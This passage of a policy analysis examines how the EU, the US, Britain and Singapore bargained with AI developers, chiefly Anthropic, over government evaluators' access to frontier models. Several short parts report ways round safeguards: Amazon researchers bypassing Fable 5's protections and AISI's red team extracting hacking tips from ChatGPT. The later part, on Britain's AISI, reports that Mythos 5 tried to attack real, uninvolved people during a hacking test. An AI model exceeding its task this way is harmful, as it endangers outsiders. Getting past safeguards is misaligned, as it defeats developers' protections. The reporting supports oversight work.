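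ENISA also has access to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model. Regnier said ENISA had received OpenAI's latest models, including Astra, before it got Mythos 5, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, so ENISA waited about a week at most. The evidence that ENISA was already testing Astra is weaker, because The Next Web attributes this to the Commission but AFP mentions only access.

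ENISA does not appear to have published any results from either model. Its 2026 assessment of EU cybersecurity, covered in November by Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026), describes Mythos as a substantial advance. The assessment leaves the effects of AI out of its threat rating while the agency studies them. As of late November, there was no public sign that ENISA had obtained Mythos 5.1 or 5.2, the latter released by Anthropic that month.

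European governments have since begun to discuss stronger arrangements than a place in a developer's programme. Hungary proposed requiring the presence of independent evaluators inside frontier laboratories, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, and its technology minister wanted the whole EU to push for an international agreement. Virkkunen said that companies' claims of danger can serve as marketing, and that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, as Таралеж's *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки* reported.

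### Four explanations for the outcome

Anthropic offered ENISA access around 31 May and let the agency start by 10 September, and these two decisions may have had different causes. Market size is not in the table below because the EU's market had no turning point in those months. The access dates are counted from Regnier's announcement, although ENISA may have started a few days earlier.

| Event in 2026 | Timing relative to the offer (31 May) | Timing relative to confirmed access (10 September) |
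|---|---|---|
| OpenAI offers its models to the AI Office, 11 May | 20 days before | 122 days before |
| Commission visits San Francisco, 28 May | 3 days before | 105 days before |
| US directive, 12 June | 12 days after | 90 days before |
| US directive lifted, 30 June | 30 days after | 72 days before |
| AI Act enforcement powers begin, 2 August | 63 days after | 39 days before |
| Commission sends first requests for information, 24 August | 85 days after | 17 days before |
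| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 95 days after | 7 days before |

An event after the offer can't have caused it unless Anthropic expected that event. Earlier events could have influenced the offer, but their dates alone don't prove that they did.

Market size alone can't explain why Anthropic changed its mind in May, because the EU was already a large market when the company refused in April. Nor does it explain Glasswing's other members well, since they include NATO, which is not a consumer market, and New Zealand, whose economy is less than a fiftieth of the size of the EU's. Anthropic said it chose partners whose software would cause catastrophic harm if attackers broke into it, potentially affecting more than 100 million people. OpenAI faced the same European market but was much quicker to offer access.

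The EU's size may still have helped indirectly. The demands of the European Central Bank and 27 governments are harder to ignore than those of one small country, and Digital Today's list includes no countries from Africa or Southeast Asia. But wealth, alliances with the United States and the location of important software companies could also explain that list. During the talks, no Commission official seems to have publicly threatened to restrict Claude's sales. If Anthropic was worried about losing European revenue, it was probably because of what the AI Act would allow later.

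The Commission had no power to compel access when Anthropic made its offer, so it cannot have won the offer by using one. But Anthropic knew the power was coming, because Regnier had publicly linked it to Mythos, and the threat may have worked in advance. The threat did not need to be very credible, because giving ENISA a place in an existing programme was cheap. If that place cost Anthropic $2m (an invented figure), avoiding a chance of about one in seventy of the maximum 2026 fine, $138m, would have justified granting it.

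The powers are a more plausible explanation for the second decision, because access came 39 days after they began and 17 days after the first requests for information. The Commission also had a reasonable legal argument by then. Mythos 5 might not have counted as on the EU market while only American organisations could use it, but Fable 5, which Techzine describes as the same model with more restrictions, was on sale worldwide. The Commission could have opened an evaluation of Fable 5 and asked for the version with the fewest safeguards.

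Yet Anthropic gave access to a cybersecurity agency rather than the AI Office, for defensive use and without the newest version. A regulator would probably have demanded something quite different. Anthropic may have offered this limited access to avoid a formal evaluation, in which case the legal threat partly worked. It could also have decided that helping European defenders was worthwhile regardless of the law. The Commission has not said whether its pressure led to the offer.

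**Competition from OpenAI.** Anthropic had held four or five fruitless meetings with the Commission before OpenAI offered access, and Anthropic made its own offer twenty days after OpenAI's. The timing of the second decision was similar, as ENISA received Astra shortly before the Commission announced access to Mythos 5. This explanation is stronger here than it would be for a true evaluation, because a security agency can use either company's model to find flaws in European software. Anthropic risked losing goodwill and customers if OpenAI became the EU's usual partner for cyber defence.

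The San Francisco visit came just before the offer, so the dates alone don't show how much the visit influenced it and how much OpenAI did. Anthropic may also have planned to expand Glasswing anyway, since an expansion to some 150 organisations takes time to prepare and the rivalry in Brussels hardly explains why Anthropic admitted Samsung. Competition also doesn't explain why ENISA still had no access to Mythos in June, July and August, when OpenAI's models were available to European organisations.

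The US lifted its restriction a month after Anthropic's offer, so lifting it cannot explain the offer. The restriction does explain why ENISA could not have used Mythos 5 between 12 and 30 June, but ENISA got access only 72 days after the US lifted it. If the restriction had been the only obstacle, ENISA should have been able to start in July.

It is more plausible that the American restriction continued informally. Mythos 5 stayed with approved US organisations after 30 June, and foreign institutions' access remained uncertain, according to Business Standard. Anthropic had also promised to cooperate with Washington on protocols for the model, so it may have waited for American consent before giving ENISA access, but neither government has said so. The unresolved security terms could also explain the delay. The two sides had only twelve days between the offer and the directive to agree on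 them, and had not done so.

The evidence supports a combination of these causes better than any single one. OpenAI's offer and the approaching enforcement powers are the most likely reasons Anthropic changed its mind in May, while American controls and the argument over terms probably caused most of the wait. Outsiders would need the correspondence between Anthropic, the Commission and Washington to judge how much each cause mattered.

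By 10 September the EU had its large market, its enforcement powers and a competing offer from OpenAI, and Washington had lifted its order, but ENISA still had not received access to the new model, Mythos 5.1. UK AISI, which had been among the first foreign bodies to test Mythos, reportedly had not either, so the reason was probably not specific to the EU.

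## The US export directive of June 2026 and bargaining with Washington

Until then, bargaining over access had been between a developer and the government that wanted to test its models. The US government became a third party on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier.

### The order and its withdrawal

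Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, an "is-informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for exports that no published rule covers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter arrived at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models on sale.

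The government cited national security but gave no details in the letter. It had learned that researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Bypassing them might give users access to the hacking capabilities of Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions. Officials may also have feared that a China-linked group would exploit the flaw, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes this motive only to anonymous sources.

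In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected to both the finding and the procedure. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that no developer could release anything if governments recalled every model with such a narrow weakness. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a transparent process set out in law.

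Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) states that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, found the same ones. Amazon's researchers had also gotten Fable 5 to write one working demonstration of an attack, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its results are right, a Chinese attacker cut off from Fable 5 could have done the same work with a Chinese model.

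Washington retreated in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access to the model, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often.

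Anthropic also promised to give US government evaluators expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign engineers to work alongside them, and set aside a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this continues earlier cooperation, so outsiders can't tell how much the order added. But the government was in a strong position to ask for these commitments because it had just switched off two of Anthropic's products.

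### What the veto does to the bargain

While such an order is in force, a foreign bloc can't buy or force its way to access, because no amount of revenue makes an unlicensed export legal. At other times, a developer still has to consider how Washington might react to a deal it dislikes. This adds a term to the cost of granting access:

*pV + qF + S > C + rH*

H is the loss that the home government could inflict on the developer, and r is the chance that it would do so because of the deal. If another eighteen-day shutdown cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue for those days, the loss would be about $330m at the third-quarter rate. The one-tenth share is invented, since Anthropic has not published what the June shutdown cost. A 15 per cent chance of such a loss would raise the cost of access from $50m in the earlier example to $100m. To outweigh that cost, the African Union would need a 20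 per cent chance of carrying out its threat rather than 10, and the EU about 2.6 per cent rather than 1.3.

Washington's threat is larger than any bloc's because it can stop sales everywhere, while a bloc can stop sales only in its own market. Deeper access for evaluators probably also raises the risk of provoking Washington, because an American official who worries about foreigners using Mythos with its normal safeguards will worry more about a foreign evaluator who has a version without them.

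A bloc that threatens Anthropic's sales puts only indirect pressure on the US government. If the EU banned Claude, Anthropic would lose an estimated $3.8bn a year and would have to persuade Washington to change its mind. That works poorly if Washington doesn't listen to the company, and the two were already at odds. The June order also weakened the threat because Fable 5 had already left the European market, so the EU could have restricted only Anthropic's other products.

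Most of the pressure on the US government was domestic. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reported on 15 June, the day Anthropic met Commerce officials, that more than 100 cybersecurity experts had demanded a reversal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met President Trump at the G7 summit in France, and Trump later said he no longer considered the company a national security threat. Several news outlets also pointed to industry criticism and a fear that foreign competitors would gain ground, though The Next Web notes that officials did not give these as reasons.

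If the fear of competitors did matter, foreign customers had some influence. The more easily they can switch to a Chinese or European model, the more the United States loses by cutting them off. An alternative supplier therefore improves a bloc's position with Washington as well as with the developer.

### The Commission's talks with the White House

The European Commission first objected in public. On 14 June it said it was assessing the effects on European users, and its spokesman Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reported that Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" the next day.

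The EU raised the ban during an official's visit to Washington in the week of 22 June. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told Bloomberg she had also raised it with the Trump administration herself and was speaking to Anthropic. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance".

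The talks produced no announced exemption for Europe. The day after they became public, Washington restored access to Mythos 5 for American organisations only, the kind of distinction the Commission had objected to. Europeans regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July along with everyone else, and no published account credits the Commission for this. Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over when its international partners could get Mythos 5, and ENISA did not receive it until September.

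Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that Washington acted for domestic security reasons and chose export controls because they were the strongest tool it had at short notice. In his view, allies were "mere collateral damage", and their attempts to protest or negotiate achieved little because they wrongly assumed that the order was about them. If he is right, the Commission was defending Europe against a suspicion that hadn't prompted the order, and it might have achieved more with an agreement that required Washington to consult it before acting.

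### Whether a licence is needed now

As of early December 2026, no published US rule appears to require a licence to give a foreign customer or evaluator access to a model. The closest was the control on exporting model weights in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The government never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

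The regulation that replaced it covers chips and computing power. Suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. A European agency does not need a licence under this rule to send questions to Claude.

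But the Commerce Department could send another letter. Mayer Brown calls the legal reasoning behind the June letter novel. The department relied partly on a provision about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied the order to foreigners anywhere. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the government lifted it within weeks, so the court may have had little reason to rule.

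WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the department's November regulation again extended export controls to remote access, this time to computing power, without waiting for Congress. This suggests that the department has not become more cautious about its authority. A developer negotiating with a foreign evaluator therefore can't rule out a second order, even though no rule forbids the deal today.

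### What states could offer or withhold instead

If Washington has a veto, states may bargain better with assets that Washington wants, or that matter to companies it listens to. The most discussed is the supply of chipmaking equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), published four months before the order, recommends that states with such specialities trade them for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models.

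Leicht proposes that a coalition of allies threaten to withhold ASML's machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips if the United States stops selling it chips. The threat would work largely through Nvidia, the American chip designer, which depends on those supplies and has far more influence in Washington than Anthropic does. Leicht intends this "coercion shield" to protect a joint effort to build a model, and he warns that doing so would use up leverage that states could otherwise bring to negotiations over access.

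Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) opposes using supplies in this way, because doing so would invite the confrontation that middle powers need to avoid. The United States could respond by attaching conditions to chip licences and cloud contracts or by using its security relationships. Its export rules already cover some chip-making equipment built abroad with American technology, so it might answer a European embargo with its own embargo on the same machines.

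The threat is also out of proportion to what evaluators need. Few governments would risk the world's chip supply to get a testing account, and Washington knows it, so the threat has a large V but a very small p. It might deter another general cut-off, where more is at stake, but even then the Netherlands, which licenses ASML's exports, would bear much of the burden for the whole bloc.

States can also offer sites, electricity and money for data centres. Chatham House's main example is the United Arab Emirates, which used its capital, energy and location to become the first international partner in Stargate, the American data-centre project, and gained access to advanced models. A developer paying a premium for computing, as Anthropic was in the third quarter, may value new capacity more than new customers.

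Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that governments should build such deals into long-term framework agreements with developers. These would set out what the government receives and the conditions on which local companies can buy. He distinguishes three risks for the importing country: rising prices, rationing when computing power is scarce, and a complete cut-off. Using several suppliers helps with the first two. In case of a cut-off, he recommends secure domestic data centres for the most sensitive uses and a less advanced developer such as Mistral as a fallback. A framework agreement could also name a regional evaluator and specify its access, though Leicht does not propose this.

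However, a country that hosts data centres still needs American permission for the chips. The November regulation introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE, with an exception for approved organisations. Chatham House had already warned that a state aligned with a superpower has few options when that power's priorities change.

A contract with the developer would not have helped in June either, because Anthropic was obeying the law. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy. They recommend negotiated guarantees of access, but these would cover a cut-off like this one only if the US government signed them too.

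Washington might not be much deterred from breaking an agreement. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht calls a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. The June order did less damage, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the following quarter. The order lasted less than three weeks, covered two models and shut out Americans as well, so a longer ban aimed only at foreigners could do much more damage. But the episode gives Washington little reason to expect lasting commercial harm from a short ban.

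Security alliances did not protect anyone in June, as Britain's refusal shows, and they may make it harder to form a bloc. Leicht expects Washington to offer individual allies data-centre investment and exemptions from export controls if they leave a coalition, and he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join one. A separate deal is more tempting to these countries than a coalition, and only the US government can offer that deal.

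Washington also leads Pax Silica, an agreement on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. The EU joined in late June, after France initially objected, and was asking for access to Claude at around the same time. Brookings does not connect the two, and any link would be guesswork. In August Reuters reported on a draft US letter telling partner governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with its own. It is unclear whether Washington sent it. If Washington enforced such a policy broadly, members might have to choose between Pax Silica and a bargaining bloc of their own.

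The most ambitious proposal is for allies to build a frontier model together. Leicht estimates that this would cost $500bn over four years, including $275bn to $300bn for about three million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them, $65bn for staff, and $80bn for subsidies to maintain support from voters and industries. The most likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. Members would irrevocably commit most of their money and infrastructure in advance, so that none could profit by defecting.

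Leicht himself doubts this will happen, because cautious governments would have to risk their finances on a speculative technical project. The project would also depend on American export policy from the start, because it would buy its chips from Nvidia. If it succeeded, European or Canadian users would have another model to use after a cut-off, and the bloc would have a much better outside option. But its evaluators would still need consent from Anthropic and Washington to test Claude.

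Brookings considers it unrealistic for middle powers to build a complete set of AI technology at home and proposes that they pool their purchasing instead. EU public authorities buy about €2tn of goods, works and services a year, compared with the €10bn of public money available for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". Governments would commit a fixed share of that spending, in fields such as power grids and telecommunications, to suppliers within the coalition. Governments already have the budget, and long contracts would give members a reason to stay in the coalition.

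World trade rules limit how far governments can favour their own suppliers, and EU members still compete over whose companies should benefit. The plan is also mainly about robots and industrial AI, where Brookings thinks American companies are less dominant. It does little for an agency that wants to test the next Claude model, though it may be sensible industrial policy. A bloc could promise part of the same budget to an American developer in return for access, but an export order could also stop that deal.

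### What the three blocs hold

The EU has the widest range of assets, and ASEAN and African states have fewer that bear directly on frontier AI.

| Asset | European Union | ASEAN | African states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | ASML's machines, optics, measuring equipment | Chip assembly and testing, especially in Malaysia | Little |
| Minerals | Limited | Nickel and tin | Cobalt, copper, platinum |
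| Data-centre sites and energy | Nuclear power in France and Finland, renewables in Iberia and Scandinavia | Large and growing sites in Malaysia and Singapore | Hydroelectric and geothermal potential, under 1% of world capacity |
| Security ties with the US | Most members belong to NATO | The Philippines and Thailand are treaty allies | No mutual defence treaties |
| Own model developer | Mistral, behind the frontier | Small regional models | None near the frontier |

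Southeast Asia's best bargaining asset is probably its data-centre sites. The November regulation requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because Washington thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). American firms can therefore fill the region's data centres more easily than local firms can, but they still need land, water and electricity from the host country.

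A host country can attach conditions to data centres. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A government could in principle ask for evaluator access in the same way. It would have more leverage once the data centres were built, because the developer can't move them. But if only one country asked, the next data centre might go to a neighbour, so the condition would work better if all the likely hosts imposed it.

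The minerals that African states control have less to do with AI. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which goes mainly into batteries. China refines most of that cobalt, so an export ban would hurt Chinese refiners long before it affected American AI developers. The November regulation also lists Congo as a restricted country, along with Libya, Eritrea and the Central African Republic. Even a data centre in Kenya would need chips licensed for the purpose before it could rent a Congolese company more than the permitted amount of computing.

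## The United Kingdom and Singapore: access agreed by single states

The United Kingdom tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, about five months before the EU's cybersecurity agency could use any version of Mythos. It acted without a bloc, had no law that compels access, and had not publicly threatened to restrict anyone's products. Market size does not explain why Britain got access before the EU. By the GDP method used above for the three blocs, British customers pay Anthropic roughly $0.7bn a year, about a fifth of the estimate for the EU and slightly less than the one for all of Southeast Asia. The same method gives about $0.1bn a year for Singapore, which signed its own agreement with Anthropic in October.

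### How UK AISI got access without a law

UK AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between then prime minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It has no regulatory power, and developers don't tell it how they train their models, according to The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Developers let it test models before release under voluntary agreements. By April 2026 it had tested at least 16 models, three of them before launch, The Decoder reported.

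The institute has far more money than its American counterpart. The government had put £360m into it by May 2026 and promised another £120m in October. Its annual budget is about £66m, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The US centre gets $10m a year, lacks a permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast. A developer that wants a government to publicly confirm its safety claims therefore has few governments to choose from.

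Britain spent much of the money on people. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agencies. Those below the senior leaders earn up to £145,000 a year, which is low by the standards of AI companies, and many gave up packages worth millions. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in April, so staff numbers don't explain the difference between the two. The Decoder blames the EU office's rigid pay and a hiring process so slow that candidates took other jobs.

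These people find faults that developers want to fix. AISI's red team, which attacks models to expose their weaknesses, got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The team passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. After AISI examined one of Anthropic's models, co-founder Jack Clark called outside testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem" (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

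Without a threat of lost sales or fines, the value of this work to the developer (S in the bargaining model) must exceed the full cost of access. If a developer values AISI's work at a quarter of the institute's annual budget, S is about $22m, less than half the $50m that access costs in the invented example. Yet developers did agree, so either access costs them much less when they trust the evaluator, or they also value what comes with the testing, such as credibility and good relations with Britain's security agencies.

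AISI's lack of power may even have helped it get access. Companies risk less by showing it an unreleased model because it can't fine them and it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. These limits also leave the public with less protection, because AISI can't order a company to fix the problems it finds or to delay a release.

Ties with the US government's testing institute also made access easier to grant, since one test could serve two governments. AISI and the US institute agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together. AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June and shared the results with the US institute, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The US institute didn't sign its own access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI until August, so AISI's early access didn't come from an earlier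 US agreement.

The developers also help pay for research that AISI organises. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are among the backers of its Alignment Project, which had £27m for research into keeping AI systems safe and controllable, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. This keeps the institute in regular contact with the companies, but it also means a government tester is raising research money from firms whose models it tests, which could make it more reluctant to offend them.

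### What the access allowed

AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. In the first part, the model had to break into target systems and retrieve hidden text. It succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The second part used "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, to test whether the model could combine such skills in a long attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still improving at that limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced better results.

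The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes the test's limits. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would get into a well-defended system. On another simulated network, built around industrial equipment, the model got stuck in the office computers and never reached the machinery.

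This gave governments an independent check on Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually dangerous, and the results partly supported it. But AISI learned all this by running the model many times, and does not report fine-tuning it or inspecting its internals.

AISI later had access to Mythos 5 too. During a hacking evaluation in July, the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the evaluation in simulation and studied the model's reasoning to find out why. According to public accounts, Mythos 5 was available only to approved American organisations that month, so AISI seems to have had access that Anthropic had not announced. The incident also shows that a test can endanger outsiders even when an experienced evaluator runs it, which gives developers another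 risk to weigh.

The institute's tests now become outdated quickly. On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest simulated attack with their safeguards off. The test had taken five months to design, build and secure, and GPT-6.2 Astra finished it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of the model, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. To stay useful to developers, an evaluator has to keep paying people to build harder tests.

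### The interruption in September

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access to it. This was the first time the institute had not tested an Anthropic model before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials told the *Financial Times* they feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. But OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week.

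AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The aim was to secure American systems first. This request is a likely reason AISI did not have Mythos 5.1. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official who said that withholding models until US tests were complete had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, American testers must have finished with Astra before AISI received it.

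The reports describe a request rather than an order. But after the June shutdown Anthropic had more reason to fear angering Washington, and nothing AISI could offer was likely to outweigh that fear.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it isn't clear whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. He credited conversations with the US government, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported.

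The two newspaper reports were seventeen days apart, a short time compared with the EU's wait for Mythos. Britain's skill and its alliance may have shortened the interruption, but they did not prevent it.

### Singapore's agreements

Singapore and Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding on 13 October 2026, the day before the company opened its Singapore office. Anthropic plans to hold technical exchanges with Singapore's testing bodies on how to evaluate models, what standards to use and how to respond to incidents. It will also share research and data with the government and advise it as it writes its AI rules, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic opens office in Singapore, partners with government on AI safety*.

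The agreement covers testing but gives Singapore no priority access to models before their commercial release. Michael Sellitto, who leads Anthropic's policy work in the region, said this at the launch, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*. He added that any organisation can apply to a programme that gives approved users the newest released models for testing their own cybersecurity. None of the published accounts mentions tests with the safeguards off.

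The two sides also differed on incident reporting. A senior minister, K Shanmugam, had asked for "full transparency immediately" when something goes wrong. Sellitto promised to share information as quickly as the company responsibly could, which leaves the timing to Anthropic.

Singapore's government was among the first foreign governments to visit Anthropic, and in 2023 the company joined a testing scheme run by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's media and technology regulator. Joint work since then has included a search for harmful answers in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. Singapore had a lot to offer, since a developer in San Francisco would struggle to do such a search well with its own staff.

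Singapore also uses Claude at 5.81 times the level that its population predicts, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*. Its income per head is six or seven times the world average, so this use is roughly what its wealth would suggest and adds little evidence of market leverage. The estimate of $0.1bn a year is therefore probably not much too low.

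Anthropic's customers in Singapore are prominent for such a small country. More than 1,500 engineers and technical staff at the government's technology agency use Anthropic's coding tool. The bank DBS, the ride-hailing company Grab and the online retailer Sea are also customers. They operate in much of Southeast Asia, so a company that wants to sell across the region has reason to keep them happy.

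Singapore also owns part of Anthropic through its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, which first invested in September 2025 and led a $30bn funding round in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models*. There is no sign that Singapore asked for evaluator access in return, and the October agreement suggests that it did not get any. The holding could make Singapore's evaluators less credible, because the state profits when Anthropic does well. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his own stake in the company to avoid such a conflict of interest.

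Agreements with two other companies fill some of the gaps. OpenAI promised in May to spend more than S$300m (about $230m) on an applied AI laboratory, training and wider use of its products. MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry, did not list model evaluation among the main aims. The spending brings jobs and skills, which a government may reasonably prefer to an account for testing models.

The Microsoft agreement is closer to what evaluators need. IMDA signed it on 12 June, the day of the US export directive. The two sides will develop ways to test models, including across languages, and explore a framework for trusted access to frontier models, according to TechNode Global. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* reported IMDA's argument that earlier access would help trusted partners strengthen their defences. Microsoft sells Claude and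 GPT models through its cloud service, but it presumably can't give access to another company's unreleased model without that company's consent.

Singapore's government does not seem to regard early access as essential. Asked in July how it would protect the country against further American restrictions, MDDI (2026) replied that frontier models help with advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these uses make up a small part of demand. It planned to use several providers and make the most of the models that remained available. This policy is sensible for a country that mainly uses AI, but it helps an evaluator less, because an evaluator needs the specific model that the developer is holding back.

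### What separates the two

| | United Kingdom | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, 2024 | about $3.6tn | about $0.5tn |
| Estimated annual revenue for Anthropic | $0.7bn | $0.1bn |
| Technical skill | More than 100 specialists who test for hacking, weapons and manipulation | Experience since 2023, notably in Asian languages |
| Alliance with the US | NATO member, close intelligence partner | Security partner without a mutual defence treaty |
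| Wealth put to use | About £66m a year for AISI | GIC's stake in Anthropic |
| Access to new models | Before release, with interruptions | No priority before release |

Britain leads Singapore on market size, skill and alliance, so the two cases alone can't show which of the three matters most. The EU helps to rule out market size, since its economy is five times Britain's and it received Mythos later, for a narrower purpose. Wealth does not explain much either, because Singapore is richer per head than Britain and, if GIC contributed even a twentieth of the round it led, put far more money into Anthropic's shares than Britain has spent on AISI.

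The remaining explanations are skill and alliance, and Australia's case can help separate them. Australia is a treaty ally of the United States and shares intelligence with it as closely as Britain does. Around the start of April 2026, it signed an agreement under which Anthropic would share findings on new capabilities and take part in joint evaluations, according to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Australia's investment in AI safety made it "a natural partner", Capital Brief reported.

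About a week later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. Australia had the alliance and the signed agreement but no record of testing, because its institute had only opened that year. Japan, which had a similar arrangement with Anthropic, did not receive the model for testing in April either.

This points to skill, though Britain's long relationship with the developers may explain some of it. A written agreement evidently guarantees little. Organisations in Japan and India, along with South Korea's Samsung, joined Project Glasswing in June to find flaws in software. Their membership isn't evidence that government testers in those countries got comparable access.

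### What a poorer small state could copy

A poor state can't buy a large stake in Anthropic or quickly become a close ally of the United States. It also couldn't afford an institute like AISI. A budget of £66m (about $88m) would be 0.4 per cent of GDP for an economy the size of Botswana's, and few finance ministers would approve that much for testing foreign software.

A smaller team is affordable, since ten specialists on AISI's highest ordinary salary would cost about $1.9m a year. Computing need not add much. At the prices Glasswing members pay for Mythos Preview, ten attempts at AISI's 32-step attack would cost between $25,000 and $125,000, even if each used its full token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's five-hour run cost about $50, according to TRT Haber. The main expense is finding people who can design a test that the model doesn't solve at the first attempt, and keeping them when a company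 offers several times the pay.

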